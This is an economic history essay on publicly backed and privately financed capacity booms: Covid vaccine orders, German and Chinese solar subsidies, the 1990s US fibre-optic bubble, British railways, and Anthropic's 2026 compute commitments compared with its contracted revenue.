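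The group concluded that governments should pay mainly for capacity, not for doses. Suppose two companies each need a plant that costs 100, and one has an 80% chance of success and the other 20%. The first will build if it expects to receive 125 on success, and the second needs 500. A government that cannot tell them apart must offer each company 500 on success to get both plants built, which costs 500 on average. Paying for both plants directly costs 200. Ahuja and colleagues would still have made the companies bear part of the cost, to deter those with hopeless candidates, and would have added a bonus for speed. Moderna's contract was close to this design.

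The estimates probably overstate the value of the largest programme. The model assumed that each candidate had a fairly low chance of success, but several succeeded, so a country that backed 27 would have paid for many it did not need. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the odds. They also found that the worldwide gains were about twice as large if manufacturers could expand supply easily, and the shortages of 2021 suggest that expansion was difficult. The case for building early still holds because the loss from a month's delay was so large. Alex Tabarrok, a member of the group, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021) that the advance orders were worth $2.4 trillion if they raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses, but nobody knows how much capacity companies would have built without them.

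### Failures, waste and the end of the orders

By the end of 2021 the American regulator had not authorised the vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax or Sanofi. The awards to those three companies in Bown's list add up to about $5.4 billion, though some of that work was useful elsewhere, since AstraZeneca's vaccine accounted for most of India's output. Ahuja and colleagues valued the country's early capacity at $390 billion, so even if all the awards had been wasted, the loss would have been less than 2% of that value. A private company could not have justified the spending this way, because most of the benefit would have gone to other people. The German firm CureVac had built a supply chain for a billion doses from scratch, and it went to waste when the vaccine failed.

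The worst manufacturing failure was at Emergent BioSolutions, one of the companies that BARDA had been paying to stay ready. Its plant made the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines. The plant was short of skilled staff, and military personnel were filling in as quality inspectors. It shut for four months in 2021 because of poor manufacturing practices, and about 300 million doses reportedly had to be destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired. On 2 March, before the shutdown, the government had awarded Merck $269 million to convert two of its plants for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but they could not fill the gap quickly. One took seven months to start bottling, and the other produced nothing that year.

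Rich countries had also ordered far more than they used. Boyer, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted 834 million excess doses in the G7 and European Union in November 2021 in *Holding the World to Account*, when poorer countries urgently needed 650 million. Some donated doses arrived too close to their expiry date to be useful. Buying too much was a reasonable precaution when nobody knew which vaccines would work, but the surplus left governments with little reason to order again.

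Pfizer's revenue from its Covid-19 vaccine fell from $37.8 billion in 2022 to $11.2 billion in 2023, and Moderna's product sales fell from $18.4 billion to $6.7 billion. Both companies had long since earned back what they spent on the first plants. In May 2023 the European Commission replaced its large outstanding order with Pfizer and BioNTech with a smaller one, negotiated deliveries spread out to 2026, and agreed to pay a fee for the doses it cancelled.

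## Solar panels, 2000 to 2026

Governments bought the warplanes and vaccines themselves, but with solar panels they mostly fixed the price of the electricity and left households and companies to buy the panels. World output of panels still grew by about 40% a year from 2000 to 2024, or about 3,000-fold in all. Germany provided much of the early demand, and companies built most of the factories in China.

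### Germany's guaranteed price

Germany tried smaller measures first. *Three Decades of Renewable Electricity Policies in Germany* (Lauber and Mez, 2004) describes a programme that paid 70% of the cost of solar roofs from 1991 to 1995. It equipped 2,250 roofs with a total capacity of about 5 megawatts (MW, a million watts of output in full sun), too little to justify a new factory. A 1990 law also made utilities buy solar power at 90% of the average retail price, far below what the power cost to produce.

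Some large German manufacturers moved production to the United States. Others built at home because they expected the government to do more. In 1998 the cell maker ASE opened a plant that could make 20 MW a year, and Shell opened one of 9.5 MW. Germany installed only 12 MW of panels that year.

Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, elected in 1998, first offered cheap loans for 100,000 solar roofs and then passed the Renewable Energy Sources Act, which took effect in April 2000. The act created a generous feed-in tariff, a fixed price for each unit of power that a plant feeds into the grid. The act, *Gesetz für den Vorrang Erneuerbarer Energien* (2000), required grid companies to connect any qualifying solar plant, take all the power it offered and pay at least the set price for 20 years.

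The price in 2000 was 99 pfennigs (about 51 euro cents) per kilowatt-hour, six times the old rate. It was also more secure. *Erneuerbare-Energien-Gesetz* (2000), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the old rate followed electricity prices, which were falling as the market opened to competition.

The government bought neither the panels nor the power. Electricity suppliers shared the cost in proportion to their sales and could pass it on to their customers. The act excluded plants in which the federal government or a state owned more than 25%.

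In 2004 the rate for a small rooftop plant rose to 57.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that paid €5,000 for a kilowatt of panels producing 900 kilowatt-hours a year would earn about €517 a year, recover its money in just under ten years, and then receive another ten years of income. The household knew the rate on the day it connected the panels, so a bank could lend against the income.

Each household kept its own rate for 20 years, but the rate for new plants fell by 5% a year. If the cost of a solar roof fell faster than that, later buyers recovered their money sooner. If the cost fell by 30% and the rate by 5%, the next household would recover its money in about seven years. The law originally ended the obligation for new plants once the country had 350 MW of solar capacity. Parliament raised that limit to 1,000 MW in 2002 and abolished it in 2003. A manufacturer that cut its prices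 could then find more buyers as long as the government kept the rate for new plants high enough. German installations rose from 139 MW in 2003 to 670 MW in 2004, 59% of the world total.

However, the guarantee protected the owners of the panels, not the companies that made them. Manufacturers had to compete with one another every year for new customers, who would receive whatever rate the government was offering by then.

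### China's factories

The German act paid for power from any panel, wherever it was made. China installed less than 2% of the world's new panels between 2004 and 2010. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Chinese manufacturers' output nevertheless grew 76% a year from 2004 to 2013, or about 160-fold over the nine years.

City governments did much to start this growth. From 2007 they offered solar companies tax breaks, cheap land, subsidies and cash investments, and manufacturers could also borrow cheaply from state banks. The cities could do this because they controlled local land and local state-owned companies, and they had reason to because their officials' careers depended partly on economic growth. Wuxi worked closely with the panel maker Suntech, and Xinyu with LDK Solar. Some cities paid part of the cost of a factory directly. In 2018, for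 example, Hefei offered 12% of the cost of a new production line.

This help made factories cheaper but did not guarantee them customers. Most customers were abroad, so Chinese companies depended on decisions by the German and Spanish governments. According to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, the central government stepped in only after the financial crisis, when European governments withdrew support and the industry had become too large to abandon. It introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011. Chinese installations rose from 0.5 gigawatts (GW) in 2010 to 11 GW in 2013.

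### Two decades of growth

The table's figures are all in gigawatts and come from *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the International Energy Agency's solar research programme.

| Year | Panel output | Change on year before | Factory capacity | Installed, world | Installed, Germany | Installed, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.24 | +41% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
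| 2004 | 1.2 | +74% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 2008 | 7.1 | +77% | 12.7 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0.04 |
| 2009 | 11.3 | +60% | 20.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 2010 | 21.4 | +90% | 34.8 | 17.3 | 7.4 | 0.5 |
| 2011 | 36.6 | +71% | 52.0 | 31.7 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| 2012 | 36.5 | 0% | 58.0 | 30.0 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| 2013 | 39.9 | +9% | 60.5 | 37.9 | 2.6 | 11.0 |
| 2014 | 46.0 | +15% | 67.3 | 40.3 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| 2015 | 62.7 | +36% | 93.7 | 50.8 | 1.3 | 15.2 |
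| 2016 | 78.1 | +25% | 104.9 | 76.6 | 1.5 | 34.6 |
| 2017 | 105.1 | +35% | 154.9 | 103.3 | 1.6 | 52.9 |
| 2018 | 116.0 | +10% | 183.8 | 109.2 | 2.9 | 44.3 |
| 2019 | 140.3 | +21% | 219.2 | 113.5 | 3.8 | 30.3 |
| 2020 | 179.5 | +28% | 326.7 | 146.1 | 5.6 | 48.2 |
| 2021 | 242.4 | +35% | 482.7 | 173.3 | 5.7 | 54.9 |
| 2022 | 378.6 | +56% | 716.6 | 241.6 | 7.6 | 105.5 |
| 2023 | 612.2 | +62% | 1,103.0 | 464.9 | 15.3 | 277.2 |
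| 2024 | 725.9 | +19% | 1,405.3 | 601.1 | 17.2 | 357.3 |

Solar panel output grew by 57% a year from 2000 to 2010, 24% a year over the next decade, and 51% a year from 2020 to 2023. The fastest growth in the table was in 2010, when output almost doubled. The output series leaves out China before 2006, which may exaggerate the early growth a little, but installations also grew by 40% a year from 2000 to 2024. American warplane production by weight grew about 2.6-fold a year, much faster than solar, but only for four years.

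Installations reached about 698 GW in 2025, up 16%, according to IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### When Spain, Germany and Italy cut back

Spain had also offered a generous tariff, and in 2008 it installed 3.3 GW, nearly half the world total. That September the government cut the rate for new plants and limited how many could qualify. Spain's installations fell to 49 MW in 2009. World installations still rose by 19%, because German installations more than doubled.

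Germany cut its tariffs next. From April 2012 a new rooftop plant below 10 kW earned 19.5 cents, about a third of the 2004 rate, and new plants above 10 MW earned no tariff, according to PV Tech's *Details of the controversial German Renewable Energy Act released* (2012). German installations fell by 85% between 2012 and 2014. Italy's fell further, from 9.5 GW in 2011 to 0.4 GW in 2014. The two countries had accounted for 55% of the world market in 2011.

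Solar panel output was flat in 2012 and rose by only 9% in 2013 and 15% in 2014, after several years of growth of 60% or more. Growth did not get back above 30% until 2015. By then, other countries had made up for the decline in Germany and Italy. China, Japan and the United States together installed about 21 GW more in 2014 than in 2011, while Germany and Italy installed about 16 GW less. But all three growing markets also had government support, through feed-in tariffs in China and Japan and tax credits in the United States. The industry survived the loss of subsidies in its largest markets only because other governments were starting to pay.

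Many manufacturers failed. In 2012, factories could make 58 GW of panels but sold barely 60% of that. Q-Cells, a German company that had been among the world's largest cell makers, filed for insolvency in April 2012, even though Germany installed more panels that year than ever before. Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in March 2013. The tariff had created demand for panels in general, which did not help companies whose rivals could make them for less.

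The owners of solar plants were better protected, though how well depended on the country. Germany's cuts applied only to new plants, so a household that connected its panels in 2004 could collect 57.4 cents per kilowatt-hour until the end of 2024. Spain later reduced payments to plants already running.

### China's cut of May 2018

By 2017 China was installing half of the world's new panels. On 31 May 2018 the government abruptly cut its tariff and stopped approving most new subsidised plants for the year. Chinese installations fell from 52.9 GW in 2017 to 30.3 GW in 2019, a drop of 43%, and did not pass the 2017 level until 2021.

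This time the industry kept growing. World installations rose by 6% in 2018 and 4% in 2019, while panel output rose by 10% and then 21%. Installations outside China rose by 65% in two years, from about 50 GW to 83 GW. The main reason was that panels had become so cheap. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that the average price fell by 91% between 2004 and 2019. A cut in Chinese demand lowered prices further, which brought in buyers elsewhere.

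Spain, for example, installed 5.3 GW in 2019, well above its 2008 record, without offering anything like the old tariff. By 2024 a developer in Saudi Arabia had bid to sell solar power for 1.29 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to de l'Épine's fact sheet for *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025*. Saudi Arabia has much more sun than Germany, and a large desert plant costs far less per panel than a small rooftop system, but these advantages cannot explain most of the difference from the 57.4 cents of 2004.

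Many governments still supported solar power in 2018, through tax credits or by auctioning long contracts. But a government can withdraw its support without destroying the market when solar power costs only slightly more than its rivals, and in 2004 it had cost far more.

### How much the subsidies caused

Costs could have fallen because of the subsidies, the experience that manufacturers gained, or competition between them. These causes are hard to separate because subsidies paid for much of the output from which manufacturers learned. The same problem arises with the wartime bomber plants.

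A rough measure of learning is how much the price of panels falls each time total installed capacity doubles. According to figures from Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, capacity grew 173-fold between 2004 and 2019, while the price fell by 91%. That is about 7.4 doublings, with a price fall of about 28% per doubling. Experience does not explain the whole fall, because larger factories, cheaper silicon, public research and shrinking profit margins also lowered the price.

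Banares-Sanchez and colleagues searched a database of Chinese regulations from 2004 to 2020 and found 78 solar subsidies in 43 of the country's 358 cities. To isolate the effect of subsidies, they compared each of these cities with a weighted mix of cities that never subsidised solar power and had followed a similar path beforehand. After a city introduced its first subsidy, its solar patents rose by 64% on average. The number of solar companies, their revenue and their exports also rose, and the gains persisted.

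Subsidies for production and research did much more for a city's solar industry than subsidies for installing panels. Van Reenen, in slides on *Ray of Hope?*, suggests this was because local buyers could get panels from other cities, and compares it to the German tariff. Production subsidies increased patenting even in cities that offered no money for research, as one would expect if companies learn by making things.

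A subsidised city might just be taking business from its neighbours, so the economists also built a national model that allowed for this. In the model, the city subsidies explain about 50% of the fall in solar prices and 38% of the growth in revenue. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 of benefits, before counting gains from lower carbon emissions.

Public support of all kinds appears to have caused more than the half of the price fall that the model attributes to Chinese cities' subsidies. The model estimates what would have happened without those subsidies, but it still includes German and Spanish customers buying Chinese panels with the help of their own countries' feed-in tariffs. The database also contains only published policies, while Chinese cities often help companies through private deals. However, the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how companies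 compete and how ideas spread between cities, which are difficult to test.

Government support probably mattered most at the beginning. In 2000, few people would have bought solar power for their own use at 99 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, when 90% of the average retail price was only 16 pfennigs. Without some government paying the difference, the market would have been limited to remote places and enthusiasts, and costs would have fallen much more slowly. By 2019 private demand could drive much more of the growth. Competition was important throughout, because support in China was spread over many cities and companies, and weaker companies could fail without stopping the industry.

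### Too many factories

Since 2000 the solar industry's utilisation, the share of capacity in use, has stayed between 50% and 74%. Some of the idle capacity consists of old lines that nobody would restart, but companies have also built well ahead of demand. Demand usually grew fast enough to catch up. The industry could make 58 GW in 2012 and made more than that in 2015, and output passed the 2021 capacity in only two years.

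The glut that began in 2023 is much larger. At the end of 2024, factories could make 1,405 GW of panels a year, 1,156 GW of it in China. They made 726 GW that year, and the world installed 601 GW. If output grew by 40% a year, it would reach that capacity in about two years, but at 16%, the growth rate of installations in 2025, it would take about four and a half. There was also a surplus at every earlier stage of production, including polysilicon, the purified silicon used in most panels. In 2021, panel factories ran at an even lower share of capacity, but polysilicon was scarce and panel prices held up.

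Panel prices fell from about 12 US cents per watt in January 2024 to 7.8 cents in December. Masson and colleagues estimate that a typical panel cost about 9.5 cents per watt to make that month. By then every wafer maker was losing money, and a growing number of panel makers reported losses for the year. Some manufacturers saved money by using thinner glass, which appears to break more easily in hail.

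Masson and colleagues attribute the extra Chinese capacity primarily to private investment. But cheap land and loans had made bad investments less costly, and cities that had paid to attract factories had good reason to keep them open. So did the owners, who had already spent their money. As a result, buyers around the world got panels for less than they cost to make, while shareholders, lenders and probably some local governments bore the loss.

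The Chinese government had encouraged the industry's growth and now had to slow it down. It tightened the rules for new factories in 2024, and fewer companies expanded. Two of the largest polysilicon producers, Tongwei and Daqo, announced production cuts that December. Prices recovered a little in 2025, when the average panel cost 9 cents per watt, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. But the industry could still make more than 1,260 GW of solar cells a year, far more than the 706 GW of panels that manufacturers shipped.

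The recovery did not last. Kim (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times* in July 2026 that polysilicon prices had fallen for five weeks in a row and that some panels in China were selling for less than 0.70 yuan per watt, about what they had cost to make in late 2024. That month China's government published mandatory limits on solar factories' energy use. *China moves to curb overcapacity in PV industry* (2026) presents the limits as a way to reduce capacity. The least efficient plants would have to improve or close.

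The government also tried to stop companies from selling at a loss. In August, eight leading polysilicon producers pledged not to sell any solar product below a standard measure of its cost (Zhang, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, 2026). New cost-accounting standards in September gave regulators a way to identify below-cost sales (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*, 2026). Polysilicon was still selling for less than its average cost of production (China Economic Review, *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war*, 2026). A pledge like this is hard to enforce because a company with an idle plant gains by undercutting the others.

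Demand may not help either. The trade association SolarPower Europe forecasts that installations in 2026 will fall by 24% in China and by 8% worldwide, which would be the first global fall since 2012, according to PV Tech. On 11 October the eight producers met in Hangzhou to discuss below-cost sales again, and this time output cuts too, according to *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026).

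## American fibre-optic networks, 1996 to 2002

Solar manufacturers had to compete for customers, but governments had promised those customers a price. The companies that laid fibre-optic cable across the United States in the late 1990s had no such promise. Investors and lenders paid for the networks because they expected internet traffic to fill them. Traffic roughly doubled every year, but many of the new companies still went bankrupt.

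The boom followed the 1995 initial public offering of Netscape, which made an early web browser, and the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened telephone markets to more competition.

### How fast the networks grew

The spending figures below come from the *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) by USTelecom, a trade association. They cover the large telephone, mobile and cable companies and are not adjusted for inflation. The route miles come from Hogendorn's *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (2004) and measure the length of the national networks, regardless of how many fibre strands each route holds. The traffic estimates are for December of each year and come from Odlyzko's *Bytes and bits* (2002).

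| Year | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Change | Route miles, with swaps and leases (thousand) | Change | Route miles owned (thousand) | Change | Internet backbone traffic (thousand terabytes a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 55.1 | – | 104 | +9% | 101 | +9% | 1.5 |
| 1997 | 65.0 | +18% | 135 | +29% | 115 | +14% | 2.5–4 |
| 1998 | 71.8 | +10% | 190 | +42% | 140 | +22% | 5–8 |
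| 1999 | 91.8 | +28% | 281 | +48% | 175 | +24% | 10–16 |
| 2000 | 118.1 | +29% | 355 | +26% | 200 | +14% | 20–35 |
| 2001 | 111.5 | −6% | 396 | +12% | 211 | +5% | 40–70 |
| 2002 | 72.0 | −35% | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2003 | 57.0 | −21% | – | – | – | – | – |

Capital expenditure grew by 21% a year from 1996 to 2000, much more slowly than solar panel output in its first decade of German support (57% a year) or warplane production by weight (2.6-fold a year). But capacity grew faster than spending because the equipment was improving so quickly. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* reports that the best equipment of 1996 could send 20 gigabits a second down one strand, and the best of 2000 could send 400. The route miles that companies owned doubled over those four years. If every route had used the best equipment of its day, one strand on each would have carried about 40 times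 as much in 2000 as in 1996, a 2.5-fold increase each year. So private money could have supported growth in capacity almost as fast as the growth in warplane production, though most of it came from better equipment and the customers to use the new capacity did not exist.

Companies also buried many more strands than they needed. Doms, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, explains that adding a strand costs little while the trench is open, but digging the trench again costs a great deal. A low share of strands in use is therefore weak evidence that the builders were irrational.

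The long-haul companies, which built networks between cities, raised and later cut their spending more than any other part of the industry. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* puts the cost of the fibre networks built from 1995 to 2000 at perhaps $2 trillion. That figure is far too high for the United States, where the large telephone, mobile and cable companies together spent about $400 billion between 1996 and 2000.

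### The belief that traffic doubled every 100 days

The builders had a forecast of demand but no guarantee. Much of the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. WorldCom, which ran one of the largest internet networks, promoted the figure, and one of its executives was still presenting it in May 2000. That autumn James Crowe, the head of the long-haul company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months, and offered this as proof that American fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

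In *Internet growth*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko traced the belief to 1995 and 1996, when traffic briefly did grow that fast. He estimated that it rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling about every 110 days. Growth then returned to its early-1990s rate of about 100% a year. Much of his evidence was circumstantial because most carriers did not publish their traffic, but CAIDA, a group that measures the internet, also estimated that traffic doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade.

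Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 17-million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that, even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would then have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and were online for less than an hour a day.

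The error mattered because it compounded while a network was under construction. A company that started building at the end of 1996 and finished two years later would have expected traffic to rise about 160-fold in that time, but it rose three- to fivefold. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) gave the correct growth rate, about 100% a year, in October 1998. Capital expenditure still rose by 28% in 1999 and 29% in 2000.

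Builders also hoped that new capacity would create its own demand. Odlyzko tested this on the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. SWITCH tripled the capacity of the badly congested link in December 1998, and traffic rose only briefly above its usual growth trend. From 1996 to early 2001, capacity grew by 165% a year and traffic by a steady 88%. This was one link, used by universities, but he found similar growth at many other large institutions.

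Even a correct forecast of traffic would not have been enough to justify the investment. Telecoms revenue grew only 26% after inflation from 1996 to 2000, while capital expenditure more than doubled. The price of carrying data was falling, and the internet was still a small part of an industry that earned most of its revenue from telephone calls.

Global Crossing, which laid a cable under the Atlantic to compete with the established telephone companies, correctly forecast how fast traffic would grow. Odlyzko (2023), in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, recalls from litigation after the crash that the company's business plan assumed traffic would double every year. But the company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Several rivals, encouraged by the belief in much faster growth, did get them, and Global Crossing had to share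 the market. It also made its position worse by expanding into networks on land.

### Loans from equipment makers

Many of the new carriers could not borrow enough from banks, so their equipment suppliers lent them the money to buy the equipment, a practice called vendor finance. In 1998 a finance manager at Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, described vendor finance as usually the lender of last resort for start-up wireless carriers, according to RCR Wireless News' *Vendors Under Constraints to Fund Carriers*. By then, equipment makers also used it to win customers from rivals. Euromoney's *Vendor finance* names Nortel, Alcatel and Siemens as lenders too.

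Suppose the plant in the earlier example, which costs 100, is a network, and a cautious bank will lend only 25 for it. The equipment maker lends the other 75, and the carrier spends the whole 100 on equipment that cost 60 to make. The equipment maker reports a profit of 40 at once. If demand fails, the bank takes the 25 that the network earns, and the equipment maker loses 35. The equipment maker therefore needs a 47% chance of success to break even. The carrier has put in no money of its own, so it stands to gain from building however small the chance of success.

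Vendor finance thus did part of what a government loan guarantee would have done for the carriers. But the equipment makers were poor guarantors, because a fall in telecoms demand would reduce both their sales and the value of their loans.

Lucent had a strong reason to ignore this, because it had promised investors fast growth and loans kept its revenue rising at the double-digit rates that Wall Street liked, according to Treasury & Risk (2002). Its sales staff pursued even unprofitable deals, and nobody heeded warnings about customers' ability to pay. Lucent extended $8.1 billion of credit in all, according to Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel*. That was about a fifth of its 1999 revenue. The SEC, the American securities regulator, later accused nine people at Lucent of winning sales with side agreements and credits that they had no authority to grant or did not disclose.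 Lucent recorded revenue from at least ten such deals in breach of accounting rules.

Shareholders could not easily see how much of a supplier's growth depended on its loans to customers. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* found that equipment makers reported these loans in many different ways, sometimes as current revenue and sometimes as future revenue.

### Capacity swaps

Carriers also traded capacity with one another. The owner of a route would sell an indefeasible right of use, a lease on fibre or on space in its underground pipes, typically for 20 years. Often two carriers exchanged rights on different routes. Many of these deals made sense because they let each carrier offer service to more cities without digging a trench.

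Hogendorn used the companies' filings and press releases to separate the routes they owned from those they shared. Of the route miles that national networks added between 1996 and 2001, 62% were shared. Global Crossing's American network had 20,000 route miles in 2001, none of which it owned.

A swap could also make a company appear to be growing. Suppose two carriers sell each other rights worth 100 for 20 years. Each records 100 of revenue immediately, treats the rights it bought as a long-lived asset, and charges 5 a year against its profits. Both report 95 of extra profit in the first year, although neither has gained a customer and no outside money has come in. Global Crossing and Qwest were among the carriers that used swaps this way. Other companies and their investors could mistake such revenue for demand.

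Swaps made competition much stronger. Measured by route miles including swaps and leases, the industry was as concentrated in 1996 as one with four equal-sized carriers, and in 2001 as one with almost 15. Measured by owned miles alone, the 2001 figure is eight. By about 2000, Chicago and Minneapolis each had 20 long-haul companies serving them, up from about five in 1990.

### The collapse

By 2001 carriers were using only a small part of the installed fibre. The consultancy TeleChoice studied 22 routes between 12 American cities and found that carriers had attached equipment to an average of 150 of 690 strands, or 22% (Channel Futures, 2001). ISE Magazine estimates 5% for 2001, possibly because its figure includes less busy routes.

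TeleChoice denied that there was a glut and warned of shortages. If traffic doubled every year and the equipment stayed the same, carriers would need every strand on those routes in a little over two years. But the capacity of the best equipment was still growing by about 60% a year. If that growth continued and carriers kept upgrading, they would need only 25% more strands each year, and the spare ones would last almost seven years.

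Prices fell because carriers had already paid for the fibre and would take almost any customer. Between 1996 and 2001 the industry's inflation-adjusted revenue per route mile fell by two thirds including shared miles, and by almost 40% counting only owned miles.

Hogendorn blames the losses on the sharing of routes and argues that the physical building was not excessive. Companies that had only leased their fibre could leave the market when they failed, unlike the American railways of the late nineteenth century, which came out of bankruptcy with less debt and went on competing. He has a good case that the country did not dig far too many trenches. But most of the spare capacity lay in the number of strands in each trench and the amount each strand could carry, which route miles do not measure. Owning the trenches did not protect WorldCom either, which went bankrupt despite owning more route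 miles than any carrier except AT&T.

Winstar, a wireless carrier, was one of the earlier failures, in April 2001. It blamed Lucent for breaking part of a $2 billion financing deal and sued for $10 billion, according to eWeek, while Lucent denied wrongdoing. Global Crossing, whose shares had been worth about $50 billion in early 2000, failed on 28 January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion, according to Caslon Analytics. Eight months later it agreed to sell its network to Asian investors, Datamation reports. WorldCom followed in July 2002 after an accounting fraud came to light. It owed about $41 billion, and its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time.

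Equipment makers lost their customers and the money they had lent them at the same time. An index of their share prices fell by 86% between March 2000 and September 2001, a loss of $793 billion, according to the Dallas Fed. Lucent lost $8.8 billion in the quarter ending September 2001, mostly in charges for job cuts and restructuring (Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Reports $8.8-Billion Loss*). Over its 2001 and 2002 financial years it set aside $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans. Its revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006 and its workforce from 153,000 to 29,800, partly because it spun off businesses (Lazonick and March's *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*).

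The American government had compensated aircraft makers when it cancelled their orders at the end of the war. Nobody owed the telecoms companies compensation, so their shareholders, lenders and suppliers took the losses. The wider economy also suffered. Doms estimates that telecoms companies accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in American business spending on information technology in 2001.

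In December 2001 the research firm RHK expected North American spending on wired networks to recover from 2003 and reach about $80 billion by 2005, according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003* (2001). USTelecom counted only $62 billion of spending in the United States in 2005, even with mobile networks included. Spending did not pass its 1998 level again until 2013, or its 1999 level until 2022. In 2025 it was $92.6 billion, according to USTelecom's *Broadband Infrastructure*, more than a fifth below the 2000 peak even before adjusting for inflation.

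### What became of the fibre

The common claim that the boom left the country with cheap fibre for the internet of the following decades is partly true. Surviving carriers took over the networks of failed ones, and in 2011 Level 3 bought Global Crossing. But the streaming video and smartphones that needed so much capacity arrived late. USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) dates the start of the streaming and smartphone period to 2009, when the fibre was about ten years old.

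Odlyzko's impression from talking to people in the industry is that carriers left much of the fibre from around 2000 unused because better fibre came on the market. Carriers commonly buried four pipes and pulled cable through only one, and some later put new cable through the empty ones. He had no firm figures and asked network engineers to supply them. If he is right, the trenches and pipes were the most durable part of the investment.

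### Britain's railways

Other private booms have ended in much the same way. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was much larger relative to the economy. Odlyzko estimates that railway companies spent, over about five years, the equivalent of $4 trillion to $5 trillion in the modern United States, or something like 30% of a year's national income, compared with about 5% for American telecoms spending from 1996 to 2001. Individual investors put up almost all the money. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) argues that they ignored reliable figures, available at the time, showing that demand would be too low to produce the expected profits. Some economists disagree, and find that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices without a bubble. The country did get its railways, but the historians consulted for *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025)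 judged the outcome less favourably than the popular story does. Investors in an earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, made a profit, although *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes that boom as wildly speculative and puts its cost at the equivalent of about $2 trillion.

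## Anthropic's compute contracts and its customers' contracts, 2026

American telecom carriers in the 1990s built networks mostly without commitments from customers. Companies that build AI data centres now usually sign a customer first, often on take-or-pay terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $1.57 trillion of signed compute contracts, of which OpenAI signed $730 billion and Anthropic $672 billion.

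A builder with such a contract has passed much of its demand risk to an AI lab, and the lab can pay only if its own customers keep buying. Anthropic had to disclose both sides of its business before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times in November.

### What customers have promised Anthropic

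Customers paid Anthropic $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. About 80% of that came from businesses that pay for each token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this measure covers money customers have already paid for future service and the unearned part of contracts they cannot cancel. It leaves out purchases that customers will probably make but have not promised. By the end of September the figure was $13.8 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research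 firm Sacra. That is less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter pace.

Anthropic has been trying to get firmer commitments by offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend that they cannot cancel. Contracted revenue grew 28% in the third quarter while total revenue grew 47%, so customers were increasing their use faster than their commitments.

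Spending by Anthropic's customers has been much stronger than their contractual commitments. By September 2026, customers who were already with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But they can switch easily. Many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever does better at a particular task. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

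### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

In October, Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Its $10.8 billion of contracted revenue was about 2% of the cloud commitments and 1.4% of the larger total. By the amendment of 10 November, total commitments had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Contracted revenue was then 1.5% of the total.

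These percentages exaggerate the mismatch, because Anthropic's commitments run to 2045 and few customers of any company sign contracts that long. It is fairer to compare only the next year. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Even if it earned all of its contracted revenue in that time, that revenue would cover only about a fifth of what it owes. The rest has to come from savings or from customers who have not committed to buy anything.

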